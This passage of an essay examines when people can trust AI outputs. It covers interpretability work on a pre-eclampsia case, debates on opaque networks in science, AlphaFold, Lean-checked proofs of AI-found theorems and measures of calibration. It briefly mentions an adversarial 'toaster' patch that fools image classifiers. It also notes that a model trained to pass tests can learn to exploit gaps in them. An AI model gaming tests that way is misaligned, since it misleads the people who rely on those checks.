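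However, quick feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. A network that learns from pathologists' labels gets feedback on whether it agrees with pathologists, even when they are wrong. During its initial training, a language model gets immediate and unambiguous feedback on which word comes next in a text, but the text may be false. Biopsy results and later survival are better feedback for a medical model, though they take longer to collect.

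A network may also learn from patterns that don't hold where it will be used. Rulers may be an excellent cue to malignancy in one clinic's photographs, so a network that learns to rely on them has had valid cues and good feedback. A nurse usually learns in the kind of ward where she will use her skill, and she wouldn't mistake a ruler for a symptom. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about learners with such common sense. Meeting them is therefore weaker evidence of skill in a network than in a nurse. This evidence is strongest when the network is trained on the same kinds of patients and equipment that doctors will use it with.

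### Recovering a network's reasons

The researchers who interviewed the nurses turned unstated reasons into ones that others could evaluate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do something similar for networks by working out which internal parts produce an answer and how they combine. A single unit is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to redescribe the activity of the first as a combination of *features*, patterns that each tend to occur with one recognisable thing, such as high blood pressure. They then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. To test the result, they suppress a feature in the original network and see whether the answer changes as expected.

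In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about, if the doctor could ask about only one. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

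The model had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found active features for it. The features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings strengthened the pre-eclampsia features, which in turn strengthened the features for visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis.

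An obstetrician can evaluate this reasoning by judging whether the findings make pre-eclampsia likely and whether visual disturbances are the right thing to ask about next. The method also avoids part of Duede's complaint about saliency maps. The researchers found a candidate for an intermediate step inside the network and showed that the answer depended on it, so they didn't have to guess the step from how the output varied with the input.

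Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. The method also did not show how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. These figures date from March 2025, and the successful cases may have been easier than those in which a hospital would most want an answer.

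Other researchers have tried to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections. They could then isolate the whole mechanism for some simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation in computer code with a single or a double mark. But these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the tasks are much simpler than expert decisions such as choosing a treatment.

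Whether this work answers Duede depends on which of his demands it has to meet. In his discussion of instruments, he asks for the general rules a network follows and when those rules fail. Studying one prompt at a time doesn't provide these. But scientists who evaluate an expert's claim usually look at her reasons for it, without requiring a complete theory of how she thinks. By this standard, the pre-eclampsia case is a partial counterexample to his third step, because someone competent could evaluate some of the model's reasons for one answer.

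His point about the reliability of the methods still has force. People name a feature by looking at examples that activate it, and the name may be too broad or wrong. Suppressing a feature can show that it affects the answer, but not that the researchers have found everything else that does. A hospital could reasonably treat such an analysis as evidence about a model's reasons, but not as a substitute for testing the model on patients. A patient would benefit from it as the physicist does from peer review, provided specialists had examined the model's reasoning about cases like hers.

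### Opaque tools and trust between scientists

Scientists face a version of the patient's problem whenever they use results they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that research requires trust between people, which can be betrayed, and not just reliance. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis trusts the statistician to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable value judgements, such as how to weigh the risk of a false alarm against that of a missed effect. Training, peer review and proper records make this trust reasonable.

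Instruments have fitted into this arrangement because someone has always understood them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that deep networks are different because they are *essentially* opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses this term for a process if people, given their limited abilities, can never know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. The developers of such a network can't take informed responsibility for how it classifies things, so the chain of trust breaks at the network.

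One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues in 2018, that looks to people like a jumble of psychedelic colours. When the patch is in a scene, image classifiers label the picture "toaster", almost regardless of what else is there. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull "toaster", but might miss a subtler error of the same sort. Koskinen objects that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use opaque tools but leaves out who is responsible for them. She doesn't deny that testing can make reliance on a network sensible.

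Koskinen accepts that an opaque network can suggest ideas. If a network proposes a drug that a laboratory then tests, the network's reasoning doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter if a chemist thinks of a molecule in a dream. The problem arises when scientists use a network's output as part of the evidence for a claim.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that this leaves out much of AI-based science. Many researchers use AI only as a source of ideas, and many others use methods that people can follow completely, such as linear regression or decision trees. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, since images,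 language and protein sequences don't come in that form.

Peters also objects to the idea that taking responsibility for something requires fully understanding it. Parents are responsible for the damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so Koskinen's requirement would imply that no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

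The example of the child shows that someone can be accountable without understanding, but accountability isn't what a scientist needs most. A parent who will pay for a broken window may not know whether the child will break another. The point about researchers' own minds is stronger. Koskinen had tried to answer it in advance by arguing that a scientific justification must be public, so that others can examine it, but doesn't have to describe the thinking that led to the claim. For example, others can examine a chemist's experiment even if the idea came to her in a dream that they can't examine.

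In a later reply, which Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen says that a researcher must be able, when asked, to describe the basis of her classifications, and that explanation programs don't make this possible. Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist cites protein deposits called amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. Peters argues that a network with an explanation program could in principle provide the same kinds of information: a map of the important regions, details of its training, and its accuracy. Developers can test the map by masking the regions it highlights and checking whether the network's performance drops.

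These two sets of reasons are more alike than Koskinen allows, but the example also supports her argument. If the map highlights plaques, another radiologist can look at them and judge whether they support the diagnosis. That radiologist then has public evidence for the diagnosis whether or not the plaques produced the network's answer, and the network has served mainly to draw attention to them. Cases are harder when the map highlights a region where no radiologist can see anything relevant. Then nobody can evaluate the first-order reasons, and the only reasons left are the network's training and accuracy.

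### The case of AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, a deep network built by Google DeepMind, is an example of such a case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, and researchers now have more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with a few hundred thousand from experiments. Nobody has tested most of these predictions experimentally, and the network doesn't provide a derivation that a biochemist could check.

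In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need good empirical evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. They don't need to trust someone who understands everything the system has learned. The chain of trust therefore runs unbroken to the people who tested the network, whose methods and results can be evaluated.

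The evidence for AlphaFold2's accuracy is unusually good. In a regular contest, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet made public, so a program can't succeed by looking up the answers. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, an advocacy blog critical of claims about AI, the assessors treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold2 was the first program to reach it. The blog also mentions a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6 percent of structural biologists said they usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. That figure describes attitudes, and the biologists could be too cautious, but it suggests that many of them think a prediction needs confirming when a lot depends on it.

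Ortmann's answer deals well with Koskinen's worry about who is responsible for the evidence, but less well with Duede's argument. Tests of AlphaFold2 show how often its predictions are right and for which kinds of protein, but they don't let anyone evaluate its reasons for predicting a particular structure. Ortmann can accept this because he holds that reliability is what matters. He and Duede then agree that reliance on the network can be justified, and differ mainly over whether this calls for a new philosophical account.

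Experts can also evaluate part of AlphaFold2's approach without reading its weights. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain lie close together, and AlphaFold2's designers built it to use such comparisons. A biochemist can see why this information should help predict the protein's shape. By contrast, there was never a good reason to think that a photograph of a face contained the information Wu and Zhang's network needed to identify criminals. Knowing that the evidence is relevant makes a lucky shortcut a less likely explanation of good results, though it doesn't show that the network has used the evidence well.

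*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that can't all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless people can derive them from established principles; and scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, drawing on an account in which knowledge belongs to the scientific community rather than to any individual. This fits the physics paper Hardwig discusses, whose result no single author could have vouched for. But a community has to be able to find its mistakes, and with an opaque network it can do so only by checking the predictions.

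The success of AlphaFold2 is not a reason to rely in the same way on its successor, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. The essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* reports that, in independent analyses, AlphaFold 3 tended to reproduce structures from its training data and made egregious mistakes. A chemist who wants to know whether a new drug will bind to a protein would therefore need evidence from tests on molecules unlike those in the training data, and the contest that AlphaFold2 won doesn't provide it.

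## Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Confirming one of AlphaFold2's predictions in a laboratory can take months, but other answers are much easier to check. Suppose a stranger says that 2,021 is not prime because it equals 43 × 47. Finding those factors by dividing 2,021 by each prime in turn takes fourteen divisions, while checking the stranger's answer takes one multiplication. Anyone who does the multiplication doesn't need to trust the stranger, who may be a mathematician, a liar or a program that guessed.

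The gap grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 20-digit primes instantly, but recovering them from the product by trying one prime after another could take decades, even at a billion divisions a second.

Suppose a company says that a new drug does no harm over thirty years. There is no quick way to check this claim, as there was with the multiplication. Researchers would have to give the drug to many people and compare them over thirty years with a similar group who didn't take it. A patient who needs treatment this year must rely on someone's judgement of indirect evidence, such as shorter trials and experience with similar drugs.

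Mathematical claims also differ in how easily people can check them. Confirming by division that 2,027 is prime requires trying all fourteen primes up to 43. Checking can even be harder than producing the answer. *Updates!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a Chinese experiment that sent 3,050 photons through a device with 8,176 possible paths and recorded where they came out. The device produces its results quickly, but an ordinary computer would need exponential time to verify them directly.

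### How a proof checker works

A proof can make a difficult mathematical claim checkable by dividing it into small steps, but long proofs are hard for people to check, sometimes even for their authors. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two computer scientists, describes two mathematicians who turned to computers for help. Tom Hales wanted to convince the world that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his results was correct.

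A formal proof, as Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, defines it, is one written in a language that a program can read and check. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is such a program. It works roughly like this:

1. A person or a model writes the claim in Lean's language and defines its terms. For example, the claim might be that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*.
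2. The person or model writes a proof. If the two numbers are *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, the proof might offer *k* + *m* as the number whose double is their sum. Automated commands can fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands this into a proof term, a complete record in which every step uses a basic rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the record. Here it confirms that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). If the proof had offered *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would have rejected it.
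5. Lean lists the axioms on which the theorem depends, which are the statements that the kernel accepts without proof. If someone has left a gap in the proof and marked it with the placeholder "sorry", the list reveals it.

Who wrote the proof makes no difference to the fourth step, and neither does the quality of the automated commands, because automation can produce ordinary proof terms for the kernel to check (Lean, 2026). A bad command wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a flaw.

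Formal proofs used to take so much work that mathematicians seldom wrote them. Models have greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude formalised the proof in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms and leaving no gaps. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to that account, OpenAI's agents resolved the problem in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the result in Lean took another 17.

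### What the checker leaves to trust

Someone who relies on Lean has to trust its kernel, since a mistake there could let a false proof through. But this is much less to trust than a mathematician's whole chain of thought. The kernel is small, experts can read it, and Lean uses the same one to check every theorem. People can also write a second checker and run the proof through both.

A greater danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

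No checker can find this sort of mistake, because what the programmer intended isn't part of what it checks. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but Succinct says that for a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this significantly easier than checking every argument in a paper by hand.

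For a well-known theorem, part of this work can be automated. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean. Readers then rely on Mathlib's statement, which many mathematicians have had the chance to read.

Proofs about machines require more trust, because someone has to describe the machine. The Ethereum Foundation examined Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs assume that Lean's kernel is correct, that the tool for extracting SP1's design into Lean works, and that the translation of the official processor description is accurate. They also assume some properties of SP1 itself, including that its memory behaves consistently. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proofs wouldn't know about these assumptions.

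### Theorems that no test could confirm

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long it takes to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A condition might be "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". A proposed assignment is easy to check, but finding one by trying every possibility takes up to 2^*n* attempts for *n* variables. For 100 variables, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. The hypothesis said that no method could avoid exponential growth. More exactly, it said that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(*cn*).

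OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, this exponent shrinks relative to *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is, but this happens extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (a clause is one condition), far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

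Nobody could therefore have discovered the speedup by running the algorithm, because its record on any puzzle that fits in a computer would look just like that of exhaustive search. The proof is the only evidence that the algorithm is faster, and Lean can check the proof without anyone running the algorithm.

Szeider also checked whether the formal statement expressed the intended result, which Lean can't do. He didn't judge the proof, but he read the statement and found that it was correct, though with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Fortnow's position resembles that of Duede's physicist, who believes a theorem because other mathematicians have reviewed it, but Fortnow's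 belief depends much less on whether a reviewer was tired or skipped a page.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One consequence concerns dividing people into two groups to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A known algorithm always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT and many other problems. Experience could not establish this, because it is a claim about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

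### Proofs about software

People have long wanted the same certainty about computer programs, but getting it took a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

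Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas Claude proved that no input up to a certain size causes a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, written for a proof checker called Rocq. Nobody will ever read all those lines, and nobody needs to, because Rocq checks them.

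The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it applies to 239 starting points for tests, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't cover code that the tests never reach, and they don't generally show that the output is right, so a program that decompresses files could return the wrong file every time without crashing.

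Proving that a program's output is right takes a fuller specification of what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, conforms to its published standard. That was possible because engineers had already written the standard, but most software doesn't have one.

Models can write specifications too, but then a person has to judge whether the model has described the right behaviour. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code. The exercise led to 16 sets of fixes, but they point out that a checked proof applies only to the specification and the formal model of the code that it uses. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in saying that experts are still necessary,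 but the program that returns an empty list shows that they are right.

### Correctness without understanding

Anthropic found its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The statement published with Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says a Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lean has checked the result, but the website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

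A person can ignore that label if she only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, but not if she wants to know what follows from that. Fortnow explains that a faster method for 3-SAT gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Someone who didn't know this might assume that the method speeds up all similar problems. Fortnow also warns that results which depended on the hypothesis may still be true. Lean confirms only one statement, and people need some understanding of the subject to avoid reading more into it.

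Understanding also helps mathematicians decide what to try next. The theorist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years as a student on a type of problem that OpenAI's system has since worked on. He says he learned a lot of mathematics from the struggle and found that he could solve hard problems. Readers of a finished proof don't get that experience.

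The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, changed its rules for 2027 partly because a correct result no longer guarantees that its authors understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organisers worry about talks at which authors can't answer basic questions. They also feared a surge in submissions, expecting 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list STOC compiled contains 1,665.

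STOC allows authors to use AI, but every submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be a listed author, not an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The call for papers also requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for the submission.

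If Lean has checked a theorem, a good video adds almost no reason to believe it. Most papers have no formal proof, and for these a good video is also some evidence of correctness, because an author who can say where the main difficulty lies has probably examined that step. But an author can learn to present a proof that a model wrote, including its mistakes.

### Between proof and opinion

Most of what people ask experts lies between a multiplication and a thirty-year promise. Usually someone can check part of the answer:

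| Answer | What people can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Every step | The kernel and the meaning of the statement |
| Program with tests | Its output for the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs |
| Forecast for next month | Whether it comes true | The forecast, until the month is over |
| Design for an experiment | Its sample size and controls | That it has left out nothing important |
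| Pension policy for forty years | Its arithmetic and sources | Its assumptions about how people will respond |
| Moral advice | Its facts and consistency | Its values |

Suppose a model designs a trial to test whether a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 2 percent to 1 percent. A statistician can calculate that the trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so she would reject a design with 200. But she may not notice that the patients most likely to have a stroke will also be the most likely to drop out.

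If a check lets some wrong answers through, the quality of the source still matters. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5 percent of the faulty ones. If a programmer's work is correct 90 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 programs, 900 correct ones and 5 faulty ones will pass, so a program that passes is over 99 percent likely to be correct. If another source is correct only 1 percent of the time, 10 correct programs and about 50 faulty ones will pass, and the chance falls to about 17 percent. If no faulty program could pass the tests, the chance would be 100 percent for both.

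The 5 percent may not stay constant either. A model trained to pass tests can learn to exploit gaps in the tests, much as the models trained without a debate opponent learned to impress the judge. A model trained to satisfy a proof checker can cheat only by exploiting a flaw in the checker or in the statement it has to prove.

### How much reviewers miss

When no complete check exists, people rely on reviewers, who may overlook serious errors. In 2025, the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) reported that they also asked the publisher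 to investigate how the article had passed peer review. The article's authors defended it, but Allender later said on the blog that one of Williams's algorithms runs faster than the article claimed was possible. If so, a reviewer could have rejected the theorem by comparing it with a known result, without finding the mistake in the argument.

Programmers have missed errors on a larger scale in software. While working on the proofs for the 123 libraries, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. Programmers had already tested this code unusually thoroughly, and Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

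Those were mostly failures that a machine can recognise, such as crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a harder kind, in which the software runs normally but breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. For instance, a bank's program might let a customer withdraw the same money twice. Automated tools seldom notice such bugs because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find them, both on past bugs and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best.

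These cases show that people and programs miss serious errors, but not how often. We can't tell from the hundreds of bugs found how many others reviewers had already caught, or how many Claude also missed. To measure a miss rate, researchers need a set of known errors, such as past bugs or mistakes planted in a paper. They also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will miss nothing. Until a hospital or journal has these figures for its own reviewers, human or AI, it can't tell how strong the evidence is when a reviewer finds no errors.

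### Where checking replaces trust

Checking an answer replaces trust in its source when three things are true: the check covers the whole claim, wrong answers can't pass it, and the person relying on the answer can run it or has good reason to believe those who did. Factorisations and formal proofs come closest to meeting these conditions. AI systems can meet them at least as well as human experts, since a proof from an unreliable model is as reliable as one from a Fields medallist once Lean has accepted it. They may do better, because few human experts have had the time to write formal proofs.

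A novice usually can't run Lean or read its statements, so she has to believe someone who says that the proof passed and that the statement means what it seems to mean. But that person can be independent of the proof's source, and many others can repeat both checks in an afternoon.

Further down the table, checking reduces what people have to trust but doesn't eliminate it. A statistician can confirm within an hour that the company correctly analysed its two-year trial of the new drug, so the patient no longer has to trust the company's arithmetic. She still has to trust someone's judgement that two years of safety are a good guide to thirty, and correct arithmetic is little evidence of that. When people want long-term policy or moral advice, they usually want help with the part that remains unchecked. A chatbot might get every fact right about a dying parent's treatment and still give bad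 advice about whether to continue it.

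## Awareness of the limits of one's competence

When nobody can fully check an answer, it helps to know how likely it is to be wrong. A physician who says "I'm not sure about this, so I'd like a specialist to see you" protects her patient in that case and gives the patient more reason to believe her when she expresses no doubt.

Suppose two diagnostic systems each get 80 of 100 cases right, and each flags 20 cases for a doctor to decide instead. System A mostly flags its own mistakes, so only 4 of its 20 flagged answers are right. System B flags cases at random, so 16 of its 20 are right. The doctor gets 15 of the 20 flagged cases right with either system. The number of correct diagnoses therefore rises to 91 (76 + 15) with System A but falls to 79 (64 + 15) with System B, whose flags the hospital would do better to ignore. The two systems have the same track record, but System A is right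 in 95 percent of the cases it doesn't flag (76 of 80), compared with 80 percent for System B (64 of 80).

The gain depends on who takes over. Cases that are hard for System A may be hard for the doctor too, so she may get fewer than 15 of them right. But the system's flags still help if she gets more than 4 right.

Hardwig made this kind of awareness a condition of trustworthiness in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). An expert whose word is good evidence must be truthful, know her subject and work conscientiously. She must also assess herself accurately, without deceiving herself about how much she knows, how reliable that knowledge is or whether it applies to the question. An honest and able physician who lacked this last quality would state her guesses as firmly as her knowledge, and her patient couldn't tell them apart.

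Awareness of one's limits involves several abilities, and a source can have some without the others:

- *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of the answers a calibrated source gives with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are correct.
- *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to one's right answers than to one's wrong ones. System A has it and System B doesn't.
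- *Abstention* is declining to answer when the risk of error is too high. It depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on its probability.
- *Knowing where one's domain ends* means recognising that a question calls for evidence or skills one lacks, however sure one feels.

### Judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When studies found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. People who believed his medical claims because of his record in chemistry were misled.

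Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who trespasses, meaning that he passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne holds that an expert in a field must have enough evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassing is easy to miss when a question belongs to several fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who confidently explains the extinction may not notice that she has left her own field.

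Someone who realises that she has trespassed learns nothing new about the extinction, but she learns that she reached her view without some of the relevant evidence or skills. Ballantyne thinks this should normally make her less confident. He considers three defences she might offer:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to contribute.* This works against astrology, but outsiders often dismiss a field they don't understand.
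- *Her own evidence settles the question.* If it did, the debate between the fields would probably have ended.
- *Her skills transfer.* In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But Ballantyne argues from wider research that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people tend not to notice when this happens. Skill also doesn't supply the other field's evidence.

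Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. This second requirement seems more useful to a patient. If she asks her cardiologist about chemotherapy, the cardiologist may well know more than she does, but can help her most by explaining which parts of her question an oncologist should answer.

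A chatbot has no specialty and answers questions about chemotherapy and tax law equally fluently. Its weak areas also don't follow the boundaries between professions. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites evidence that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. A model could therefore be reliable about breast cancer and unreliable about a rare tumour, even though one oncologist might treat both. A patient can ask whether her cardiologist has trained in oncology, but no similar question to a chatbot would reveal this gap.

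### Measuring confidence

To measure calibration and discrimination, a tester needs a set of answers with stated probabilities and has to know which answers were right. Let *p*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them over *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0, and a source that always states 50 percent scores 0.25. Calibration and discrimination both affect the result. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the answers into bands, such as 80 to 89 percent and 90 to 100 percent, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers:

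ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |average confidence in band *b* − share right in band *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in the band, so larger bands count for more. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

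Suppose System A states 20 percent confidence in the cases it flags and 95 percent in the rest, while System B states 80 percent in every case. System C gives the same answers as System A but states 90 percent confidence in the cases A flags and 99 percent in the rest.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| B: always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
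| C: 99% or 90% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.875 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. System C ranks its answers as well as System A does, but a patient who takes its 90 percent confidence literally will believe answers that are wrong four times out of five. If engineers have enough cases with known answers, they can correct System C by replacing 99 with 95 and 90 with 20. This kind of correction can't help System B, because all its answers have the same confidence.

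### Forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters show that people can be well calibrated. By the statistician Dawid's definition, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. In the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler compared thousands of rain forecasts from Chicago with the weather that followed and found that the stated probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. Forecasters state a probability, find out within a day or so whether it rained, and do this for years, so they get more regular feedback than most other experts.

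Physicians, for instance, may never hear what became of a patient they sent home. In one online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases. They were right in 55.3 percent of the easier cases and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The scale didn't ask for probabilities, so 6.4 need not mean 64 percent, but confidence clearly fell much less than accuracy. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Misplaced confidence is dangerous because physicians use their assessment of their own thinking to decide whether to seek more information or help (Meyer and Singh, 2016).

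Trainees show a similar problem. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that differences in average confidence between internal medicine residents accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in their average accuracy, so a patient could not have found the better residents by choosing the more confident ones. The residents wanted to consult another source in 68 percent of the cases they got wrong and 59 percent of those they got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their wish to consult another source was not much better than System B at flagging errors. Yet the residents found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them. They seem to have had some sense of which cases were hard, but it had little effect on when they wanted help.

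Part of the explanation may be that judging a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making it. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, which reports a small study in dermatology, suggests this explanation. A doctor who has never heard of a disease can't diagnose it or notice that she should have considered it.

These results probably make physicians look somewhat worse than they are. Mistakes on written cases have no consequences, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes this limitation in its own results, which showed residents to be only slightly overconfident on average. Still, a confident manner is poor evidence that a physician is right about a difficult case. A hospital can compensate by requiring a second opinion for certain kinds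 of case, whether or not the physician has doubts.

### Classifiers that can decline

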